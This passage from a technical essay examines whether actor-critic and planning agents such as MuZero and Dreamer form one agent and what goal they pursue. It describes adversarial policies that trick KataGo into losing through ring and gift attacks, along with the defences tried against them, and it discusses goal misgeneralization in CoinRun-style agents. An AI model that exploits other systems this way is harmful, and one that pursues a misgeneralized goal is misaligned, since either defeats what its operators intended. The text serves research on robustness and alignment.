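The mouse must be able to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine it repeating the trial many times under the new conditions, and they look at its decision rule once it has finished learning. Moving the cheese in a single trial after that would not be a fair test, because the mouse could not adapt.

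A further experiment separates goals from means. Suppose the chance of cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the slipperiness of the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The arrow from Ũ remains in this kind of test, because U has no further effects to cut off. It disappears only if the mouse's decision has no effects at all. Kenton and colleagues call such an arrow terminal. It runs from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision, and decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

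An experimenter finds the arrows by changing one mechanism and checking whether a second responds, while holding the rest fixed. Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure correctly identifies the agents under several assumptions, including that every agent makes the best available choice in every situation.

### An actor and a critic

The paper applies the method to an actor-critic system with a single decision to make. The critic outputs Q, a list with an expected reward for each action. The actor picks an action A, which influences the state S, which determines the reward R. The actor's utility is Y, the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is W, which is higher the smaller its error:

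Y = Q(A)

W = −(R − Y)²

Suppose the delivery robot works this way in a building with two corridors. The left one gets it to the loading bay with probability 0.3 and the right one with probability 0.8. At the bay it earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and anywhere else with probability 0.1. An accurate critic outputs

Q(left) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

Q(right) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

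and the actor turns right.

Building work then reduces the chance of reaching the bay through the right corridor to 0.1, so the expected reward for turning right falls to 0.18. If the actor's rule stays fixed, the critic still adapts, lowering its estimate for right to match. But if the critic's estimates stay fixed at 0.34 for left and 0.74 for right, the actor does not adapt, because turning right still gives the highest Y. The graph therefore has an arrow from S̃ to Q̃ but none from S̃ to Ã. The actor responds to the corridors only through the critic, so when both can adapt, the critic lowers its estimate and the actor turns left.

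The method finds two agents, an actor with utility Y and a critic with utility W, and neither maximizes reward. The critic does just as well by correctly predicting a low reward as a high one, and the actor would follow the critic's estimate just as readily if it were wrong. But together they chose the corridor with the higher expected reward both before and after the building work, so the whole system does seem to be trying to influence the state and the reward.

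This mismatch can mislead a safety analysis. Kenton and colleagues report that in 2019 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether causal diagrams are reliable for working out a system's incentives. His example was a diagram of the same system in which only the critic is an agent, which seems reasonable because the actor just follows the critic's advice. In this diagram, the critic's output affects W only through Y, and neither S nor R lies on that path. The standard single-agent analysis would therefore conclude that the system has no incentive to control the state or the reward, which is clearly wrong for a robot that picks its corridor to reach the bay.

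Kenton and colleagues reply that the diagram is wrong, because their method identifies the actor as an agent as well. This explains the mistake but doesn't yet give the right answer about incentives. The single-agent analysis can't handle two agents, and a new one would have to capture the influence that the actor and the critic have jointly. The paper leaves that to future work. It also presents a coarser diagram that leaves out Q, Y and W:

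A → S → R

In this diagram, A is the only decision and R is its utility, so the single-agent analysis applies and correctly finds an incentive to control both S and R. Kenton and colleagues say the diagram is also accurate, but they don't prove it.

### When two agents count as one

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) supplied the missing proof in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They treat a group as a collective agent if doing so correctly predicts what the group will do, including after changes. They make this exact using causal abstraction, a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one.

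The modeller first decides which detailed variables correspond to each simple one. A function τ translates the values of the detailed variables V into values of the simple variables V*, and a function ω translates changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the simple ones. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every change y that ω can translate,

P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y))

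For a simple model to be an abstraction of a detailed one, making a change in the detailed model and translating the outcome must give the same probabilities as translating the change and making it in the simple model. The abstraction is strong if every change in the simple model also has a counterpart in the detailed one.

Proposition 17 states that the coarse diagram is a strong abstraction of the actor-critic system, and that its single agent makes the best choice with reward as its utility. The core of the proof is a substitution. Write s(a) for the probability that action a leads to the bay, r₁ for the chance of a reward at the bay and r₀ for the chance elsewhere. The critic's estimate is

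Q(a) = s(a) · r₁ + (1 − s(a)) · r₀

which is exactly the expected reward of a. The actor picks the action with the higher Q, and the single agent in the coarse diagram picks the one with the higher expected reward, so they always make the same choice. After the building work, for instance, both models predict a left turn.

Both ways of counting are therefore correct. There are two agents, neither of which maximizes reward, and together they form one agent that does.

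The one-agent description leaves out the critic. If an engineer swapped the critic's two estimates, the robot would turn the other way, but the coarse diagram cannot represent this change. The description is reliable for changes to the corridors, the rewards and the action, but not for changes to the critic.

It also requires the critic to estimate the value of both actions correctly. Jørgensen and colleagues build this into their detailed model, although the critic's utility does not guarantee it. Suppose that before the building work the critic rates the right corridor at 0.20 instead of 0.74. The actor turns left, and the critic's estimate for left is correct. Neither the actor nor the critic can do better by changing alone, so the robot keeps going left, while the one-agent description predicts a right turn. The world model and policy can get stuck in the same way when they train as players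 in a game.

Parts that share an objective don't necessarily form one agent. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose between two options and receive the same utility. They could be two robots carrying a shelf, which each receive a utility of 1 if both go left, 2 if both go right, and 0 if they split up. A single agent controlling both robots would always go right. But if each robot just makes the best response to the other's choice, going left together is also stable, because a robot that switched alone would get nothing, and so the one-agent description is invalid. It becomes valid if each robot chooses on the correct assumption that the other will respond to its choice.

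The method in *Discovering Agents* makes the opposite mistake with shared objectives. When a person and a robot assistant have the same utility, it assigns all their decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues describe as incorrect. So even if all of an agent's modules trained on one objective, that would not settle whether they form one agent, since the person and the robot may be separate agents despite their shared utility. A shared objective isn't necessary either, because the actor and the critic form one agent with different objectives.

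A group can also behave approximately like one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country pollutes. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. Under a voting system that gives citizens a reason to report honestly, the prediction error was 95.0% lower than if they had predicted no change. With median voting it was 88.6% lower. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9.3% higher. The citizens were the same in all three cases, so the difference came from the rule that combined their preferences. In MuZero, the hand-written search plays a similar role by combining the networks' outputs into one move.

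### What changes when training stops

In the actor-critic example, both parts adapt fully after every change. This describes a system that retrains each time, not a finished product with fixed parameters. The difference is easy to see if only some parts retrain after the building work:

| What retrains | Critic's estimates (left, right) | Robot's turn | Turn the one-agent description predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
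| Actor and critic | 0.34, 0.18 | Left | Left |
| Only the actor | 0.34, 0.74 | Right | Left |
| Only the critic | 0.34, 0.18 | Right | Left |
| Neither | 0.34, 0.74 | Right | Left |

The one-agent description is right only in the first row.

Proposition 16 gives a more general reason to expect this. Jørgensen and colleagues call a mechanism independent if it stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms, as a network's parameters do once training ends. They call an agent non-trivial if its policy changes in at least some circumstances. Without this condition everything would be an agent, since even a rock maximizes a utility that never varies. The proposition states that a decision made up entirely of independent mechanisms cannot be a non-trivial agent in a strong abstraction.

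The proposition also requires the simple model to keep every distinction between the situations in which the decision is made. Suppose a robot's finished policy is to turn left at a fork when a warning light is on and right when it is off. The light is on one day in five, and later three days in five. If the simple model records only that the robot is at the fork, the robot's chance of turning right seems to drop from 80% to 40%, as if the policy had adapted, when only the frequency of the light has changed.

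Under this definition, a finished MuZero would not count as an agent, even though it can beat people at Go. It chooses different moves in different positions, but the definition treats this as one fixed policy responding to what it observes. Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence, saying that the training process of a reinforcement-learning system is an agent but the policy it produces generally isn't. They make the same point about a thermostat. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would work as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with its designers is therefore an agent. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

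Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, discussed a possible middle category in the comments on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which summarizes the paper. He uses "proper agents" for things that are agentic in themselves and don't just inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. People are proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Everitt described this idea as half-developed.

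*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) shows that any agent that can adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. This suggests that a finished system would need such a model to qualify as an agent. MuZero has a module called a world model, but it isn't necessarily a causal model of this quality. Jinke He and colleagues found that the model's errors tended to be larger for actions the agent seldom takes, which are often the ones that matter when something changes.

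Even continued training doesn't guarantee that the one-agent description is right at every moment. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that their models describe the outcome of learning, not the process. When several agents learn at once, their strategies can cycle without settling, which the models do not capture.

### Adding a world model and a search

The actor-critic example has one step, no world model and no search, so Proposition 17 does not directly apply to MuZero or Dreamer. The rest of this subsection informally extends the two papers' methods, and its conclusions are not results from either paper.

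Suppose we replace the critic with a world model and the actor with a search that compares both corridors. The world model predicts where each corridor leads and what reward follows, and the search computes expected rewards of 0.34 and 0.74. The substitution in the proof still works as long as the expected rewards are correct, even if the predicted states are wrong. For example, a value-equivalent model could predict that the right corridor leads to an imaginary spot worth 0.74.

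The search also removes a part that needs retraining. In the table, the robot kept turning right when only the critic retrained, but a robot that searches would turn left as soon as its world model was correct. After a change, MuZero should therefore behave like one reward-maximizing agent sooner than Dreamer.

But MuZero's search also uses a policy prior, which can be out of date. Suppose the world model has learned about the building work, but the prior still gives turning right a probability of 0.95. If we use the simplified PUCT rule from the six-simulation example and every visit returns the expected reward, the search doesn't try left until simulation 37. After 50 simulations, right has 40 visits and left has 10, so the robot still turns right. With 800 simulations, Grill and colleagues' formula gives left a share of about 74%. Whether MuZero acts like one reward-maximizing agent can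 therefore depend on how long it searches as well as on what its networks have learned.

Tasks with many steps add a further difficulty because the mechanisms form a loop, in which the value function depends on the policy, the policy learns from the search, and the search uses the value function. A loop can have several solutions, as the two robots with the shelf showed, whereas the actor-critic example has only one because its mechanisms do not form a loop. If the values are correct in every state and the agent compares every action, the loop can settle only on optimal behaviour, which is a standard result in reinforcement learning. MuZero learns mostly from its own games, and its search leaves out many actions, so it can also settle on worse behaviour.

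An exact version of Proposition 17 for MuZero would therefore have to assume that its predictions are correct even for actions the agent has stopped taking, and that its search is long enough to overcome a bad prior. An approximate version seems more realistic. Researchers could change a simple environment in many ways, retrain MuZero after each change, and measure how often a pure reward maximizer would have made the same choices, much as Jørgensen and colleagues did with the countries.

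The number of agents at the detailed level is also less clear than in the actor-critic example. Dreamer's world model, critic and actor have separate losses, so the method of Kenton and colleagues would probably count them as three agents. MuZero's functions share a single loss. If we treat each function as a decision whose utility is the negative of that loss, the method would identify one agent, whose utility is accurate prediction. But the method is unreliable when decisions share a utility, as these do.

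### How much depends on the description

All of these counts depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out only the readings makes it the utility. They find none of these descriptions unreasonable. Kenton et al., *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, the abstract of the journal version, states that the method discovers agents for a given set of variables and under certain assumptions.

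In the forum discussion, zac_kenton wrote that he expects a coarser choice of variables to preserve whether there is any agency, but not the exact number of agents, though he had no results yet to support this. Ryan Carey made the more basic objection that applying the definition to a physical system requires someone to decide first what counts as a policy and what counts as a representation of an action's effects. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Everitt replied that if a situation repeats many times, the ordinary variables of each round are enough to derive a natural division. With a slot-machine player, for example, the rule for choosing a machine carries over from one round to the next, and this rule is the policy.

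Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the problem is unavoidable. On a common account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that establishing each of these four properties requires a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

The boundary around a neural network agent could include all its layers or only the last few, and quantities such as the optimal policy can change with that choice. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the causal variables used to describe it, as Kenton and colleagues point out. Goals are a problem because any system's behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, for example, could have that as its goal. A fixed policy is adaptive if any change in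 output counts as adaptation, but not if we regard the policy as a single function that always gives the same answer to the same input. This last choice also determines whether MuZero is an agent once its training has finished.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to future work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong for the actor-critic example. We can include the critic or leave it out, but either description makes predictions that can be wrong. The one-agent description fails for a robot with a finished critic, whichever frame we prefer. Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion for choosing between frames, but they don't settle on a criterion.

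Whether it is best to describe the combined system as one agent or several depends on what someone wants to predict. Treating it as one agent is enough to predict where a robot will go if a corridor closes and training continues. But an engineer who plans to replace the value function needs a description that includes it.

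## What goal does the combined system pursue?

An actor and a critic together act as one agent that maximizes reward, as long as the critic's estimates are correct. In a trained system, some estimates are wrong, but MuZero's search still uses them because the real reward arrives only after the agent has acted. The goal MuZero pursues therefore depends on how its search scores imagined paths.

### Reward and value in the score of a plan

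For a path of n imagined actions, the score is the return G from the backup stage:

score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ · v(sₙ)

Here g predicts the rewards and f estimates the value of the last state. A longer path replaces part of the value estimate with predicted rewards, but at MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997 this happens very slowly:

| Steps to the last state | Weight of its value |
|---|---|
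| 1 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.985 |
| 15 | 0.956 |
| 50 | 0.861 |
| 100 | 0.740 |
| 231 | 0.500 |

If a game gives 1 point at every step forever, and the total discounted return is 333.3, then on a five-step path the predicted rewards contribute 4.97 and the value contributes 328.4. An error of 10 points in the value would change the score by 9.85, about twice the contribution of all five rewards.

The predicted rewards can still decide which plan wins, because the search depends only on which score is higher. In the six-simulation example, the value function scored the left turn higher, but a single predicted reward of 1 made the robot turn right. Predicted rewards matter most when the plans being compared end in similarly good situations.

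In board games, the loss that Schrittwieser and colleagues use has no reward term, so g is never trained to predict the result. With no predicted rewards and no discount, the score of a path is just v(sₙ), with the sign depending on whose side the program is considering.

According to the appendix by Schrittwieser and colleagues, MuZero's search uses the network's predicted value even on paths that reach the end of the game, whereas AlphaZero's search uses the true result there. A checkmate in MuZero's tree therefore counts as a win only if the network predicts a win, and real game results affect MuZero only through training.

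### The dispute over AlphaZero

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) argued that AI safety researchers had misunderstood what reward does. On his account, reward controls how training changes a network's parameters, and this doesn't by itself create a system that seeks reward. DreamerV3's actor fits this description well, because returns shape its training but the actor doesn't calculate them when it acts.

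A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* objected that AlphaZero is an important exception, because advanced systems will plan and search too. Someone, apparently Turner, replied that it isn't an exception. If training produces an evaluator from a reward signal and a tree search then uses that evaluator, it doesn't follow that the whole system optimizes the reward signal or cares about it. The system might instead pursue something that accompanied reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. He conceded that reward would be the target if most of the optimization came from searching on the reward directly, but denied that AlphaZero works this way.

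The commenter answered that tree search converges on the correct values. In a sufficiently large tree, every line of play reaches the end of the game, where the true result is known, so the evaluator's errors stop affecting the search's result. The network is then only a cache, which saves the search from recomputing values but doesn't change what it computes. If the network overrates captures, enough search will find the positions where a capture loses the game.

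As evidence, the commenter pointed to Go programs that give up territory when they are ahead, to make the win safer, and take big risks when they are behind. This suggests that they pursue winning rather than a large margin. But it doesn't show that search is responsible, because AlphaZero's value network also learns from wins and losses, and could rate a safe narrow win above a risky large one without any search.

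Each side is right about some positions. Suppose AlphaZero's network rates the position after a queen capture at 0.9, but the opponent can reply with checkmate. A search that looks one move further finds the true result, −1, and soon stops favoring the capture. If the loss comes 40 moves later, 800 simulations are unlikely to reach it, so the choice depends on the network's estimate. Near the end of a game, AlphaZero's search is therefore partly based on the real reward, while in the opening it relies almost entirely on learned estimates. Another commenter similarly described AlphaGo-style agents as a mixture of direct reward maximization and learned heuristics, where the search trains the heuristics and the heuristics guide the search.

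### What does more search converge on?

Schrittwieser and colleagues also describe tree search as converging on the optimal policy, or on the value under best play in a two-player game, citing Kocsis and Szepesvári's 2006 analysis of an earlier search rule. However, a search can only converge on what is optimal in the model it searches. AlphaZero's model consists of the true rules and the true results of finished games, so the commenter's argument works in principle for AlphaZero. MuZero learns its model, so its search may converge on a policy that isn't optimal in the real environment.

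In Atari, the weight γⁿ shrinks towards zero as paths get longer, so a long enough search would make errors in the value function negligible. The search would still depend on the predicted rewards and transitions. If g predicts 20 points for the parcel in the left corridor when the true reward is 2, running more simulations won't correct the error and will make the robot turn left more reliably.

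In board games, even the value errors keep their full weight at any search depth, because γ is 1. A path of 200 moves ends with an estimate from f, just like a path of two moves. The comparison with a cache therefore fails. A program can check a cached answer by recomputing it from the original data, but MuZero's board-game search has no original data and can only replace one network estimate with estimates for later imagined positions. These later estimates are often better, which is why long searches helped MuZero so much in Go, but they are not guaranteed to be.

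The commenter also argued that the system eventually corrects its mistakes, because its value estimates derive from reward. This is a good argument about training: once the robot has collected an overrated parcel, training corrects the prediction for it. "It pursues reward" therefore describes a MuZero that is still learning better than one with fixed parameters. Once its parameters are fixed, MuZero pursues high predicted returns, with some bias towards actions its policy prior favours. Those predictions track reward well where training has corrected them, but may not elsewhere.

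A system that doesn't quite pursue reward isn't necessarily safer. Another participant in the discussion granted that deep learning often fails to reach the policy with the highest reward, but argued that if a system would be unsafe even when its learning works perfectly, errors in the learning are unlikely to make it safe.

### Why search favours overestimates

Errors in the estimates can do harm even if the estimates are too high as often as they are too low. A search picks the option with the highest estimate, and an option is more likely to have the highest estimate if its value is overestimated.

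Suppose a robot can take a familiar corridor or one of several unfamiliar ones. The familiar corridor is worth 0.6, and the robot estimates this correctly. Each unfamiliar corridor is worth 0.5, but the robot estimates it at 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. These estimates are correct on average, and the robot would always choose the familiar corridor if it knew the true values.

| Unfamiliar corridors | Chance of picking one of them | Average predicted value of the choice | Average true value of the choice |
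|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.650 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.688 | 0.513 |
| 9 | 99.8% | 0.700 | 0.500 |

When the robot has more corridors to compare, it predicts a better result but gets a worse one. With nine unfamiliar corridors, it does slightly worse than picking at random, which would average 0.51.

MuZero's search is less exposed to overestimates than this because it averages many estimates and its policy prior keeps most simulations on familiar actions. Training also helps correct overestimates, since the agent seeks out situations it overestimates and then observes the actual results. Underestimates can last much longer because the agent avoids the situations it underestimates. The overestimates that survive training tend to be in situations the agent never reached. They do little harm until something brings the agent there, such as an opponent who has learned where they are.

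### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is a superhuman Go program that, much like AlphaZero, trains by self-play and picks its moves by tree search. Its search uses the true rules of Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. In their own search, they used KataGo's policy network to choose its replies.

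The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely, so Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker against the protected version.

The second attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Its play is otherwise so poor that it loses to human amateurs. For most of a typical game, KataGo's value network predicted with more than 99% confidence that KataGo would win, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games without computer help.

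More search helped KataGo, but only slowly. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, enough to make it far stronger than humans. At 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as many, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. That much search can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The commenter was right that search corrects the evaluator's errors when it uses the game's true rules, but in these positions it corrects them much too slowly to be of practical use.

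KataGo's developers then started 0.08% of its training games from positions partway through the ring attack. The existing attacker soon won almost no games, but it regained much of its strength with further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested newer versions of this defence and two other defences. For the first of these two, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they trained a new Go program based on a vision transformer, to check whether KataGo's type of network caused the weakness.

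| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | Ring | None | 100% |
| Original KataGo | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original KataGo | Ring | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| Original KataGo | Ring | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 100,000 | 17.5% |
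| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% |

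Every defence failed against some new attacker, usually one that used another form of the ring. These variants look nearly the same to people, who find them equally easy to defend against. But the new attacks took more computation to find, and search was sometimes very effective, as in the drop from 81% to 4%.

The gift attack shows that a system can plan with the true rules and still misjudge where an exchange will lead. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

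Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. If a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots, those blind spots never make it lose, so training gets no signal to correct them. MuZero also learns board games through self-play. Neither team attacked MuZero, but it would probably be at least as vulnerable, because its search has no access to the true rules or results.

### Has anyone seen a planner pursue the wrong goal?

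KataGo made terrible mistakes, but it didn't pursue an aim other than winning. When a system does, researchers call it goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines this as learning a goal that appears correct during training but turns out to be wrong in use. The standard example is an agent in the video game CoinRun that earned a reward only for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the end.

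*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives conditions that distinguish goal misgeneralization from ordinary failure. The system must behave well in training and badly in the new setting, while still showing its capabilities there. It must also remain nearly optimal at some non-trivial task, such as reaching the end of the level. KataGo meets the last condition only if "reach positions that the value network rates highly" counts as such a task. Almost any agent that searches over learned values does that well, so calling it KataGo's goal tells us very little.

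No published experiment appears to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in a MuZero or Dreamer agent. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) describes the nearest case, a driving agent that plans in a learned world model and scores its plans with a reward model learned from human preferences. The agent failed when the colours of the road and the grass both changed. The researchers think the reward model had probably learned to associate grey with road and green with grass. That association could have led the agent to pursue the wrong goal, staying on grey surfaces rather than on the road. But with both colours gone, the reward model could not reliably guide any plan, so the agent didn't competently pursue a different goal. A better test would make the grass grey and the road some other colour.

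In other experiments, planners lost their abilities in new situations. *Tape* (2026) tested a DreamerV3-style agent in simple artificial worlds whose rules changed after training. The world model's errors roughly quadrupled by the sixteenth imagined step, and the agent succeeded in about 3.6% of attempts, compared with 18.7% for a planner that used the true rules. The task was hard, since even the planner with the true rules usually failed, but the gap suggests that the learned model was a large part of the problem.

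In CoinRun, the agent is rewarded for touching a coin, which is always at the end of the level during training. A MuZero agent's reward predictor could therefore respond only to the end of the level without having a higher loss, and its value function could learn the same shortcut. If someone then moved the coin, the search would plan an efficient route to the end of the level instead of to the coin. MuZero's loss would not even require the latent state to represent the coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) describes a CoinRun agent without a world model whose internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all.

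Dreamer's decoder is trained to reconstruct the screen image, so its latent state would probably include the coin. We still wouldn't know what goal the system pursues, because the reward predictor and the actor might not use that information.

### Would checking each module reveal the goal?

An inspector could start with the reward predictor. For the MuZero agent in CoinRun, a good test would be to show the agent levels with the coin in the middle and see whether the predictor assigns reward to the coin or to the end of the level. But a correct prediction wouldn't be enough to establish the system's goal, because the value function accounts for most of the score and could still rate the end of the level highly. In a board game, the reward predictor doesn't contribute to the score at all.

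The value function is harder to interpret. A high value for the end of a corridor might mean that there is a reward there, or that the agent usually finds one soon afterwards. The inspector's conclusion also depends on which situations they test. KataGo's value network predicts the results of ordinary games well and would pass any test based on them, but it badly misjudges groups of stones that form a ring.

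We could find that a Dreamer agent's critic is perfect and still learn little about what the agent will do, because the actor doesn't use the critic when choosing actions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that an agent's goal can misgeneralize even when its critic has learned the true value function.

The world model affects the outcome too, even though it contains no preferences. Suppose the delivery robot's reward predictor wrongly assigns 12 points to a poster of a loading bay. The real bay is worth 10, and both are three steps away, the poster behind a swing door. At a discount of 0.9, the search would score the poster at 9.72 and the bay at 8.1. If the world model wrongly treats the swing door as a wall, the search finds no route to the poster, and the robot delivers its load to the bay. If an engineer then corrects the world model, the robot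 goes through the door to the poster and receives no reward.

Someone who inspected only the world model would have seen an improvement. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues more generally that if a planner's reward model is biased, a more accurate transition model can worsen goal misgeneralization, because the planner gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

Modules that pass every separate test can also fail when combined. The inspector might test f's value estimates on latent states that h computes from real camera images, and test g on the actions the robot normally takes. But during a search, g must also predict the results of unusual actions, such as driving into the crates, and may output a latent state unlike any that comes from a real image. If f gives that state a high value, the robot may drive into the crates. Neither test would have covered this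 state, because it occurs only when the search feeds one network's output into another.

The opposite mistake is also possible. The imaginary corridor spot worth 7.2, which averaged a clear corridor and a blocked one, would fail a test of realism even though it gives the search the right average value.

Replacing the reward predictor and value function while keeping the world model may not correct the goal either. *AnyGoal* (2026) tested world models on tasks with changed goals. A model trained on the Push-T task did poorly on Avoid-T, which requires only familiar movements in two dimensions. The individual states and actions were familiar, but their combinations were rare in the expert demonstrations used for training. A world model trained on the pursuit of one goal may therefore work poorly for planning toward another.

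Checking each module separately still helps to find which one caused a known failure, particularly in MuZero, where an engineer can record the whole search. To discover the goal, it is better to test the combined system in situations where the possible goals lead to different actions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tried a formal version of this in a small grid world, comparing how well an agent's path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits a simple mechanical rule. When the goal was moved, the method classified an agent as goal-directed whether it reliably went to the old location or found the new one, but not if it had lost its ability to navigate.

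The inspector could move the poster to the opposite side of the building from the bay and see where the delivery robot goes. The robot should plan with as many simulations in the test as it will use at work, since a robot that goes to the bay with 50 simulations might find the route to the poster with 800.
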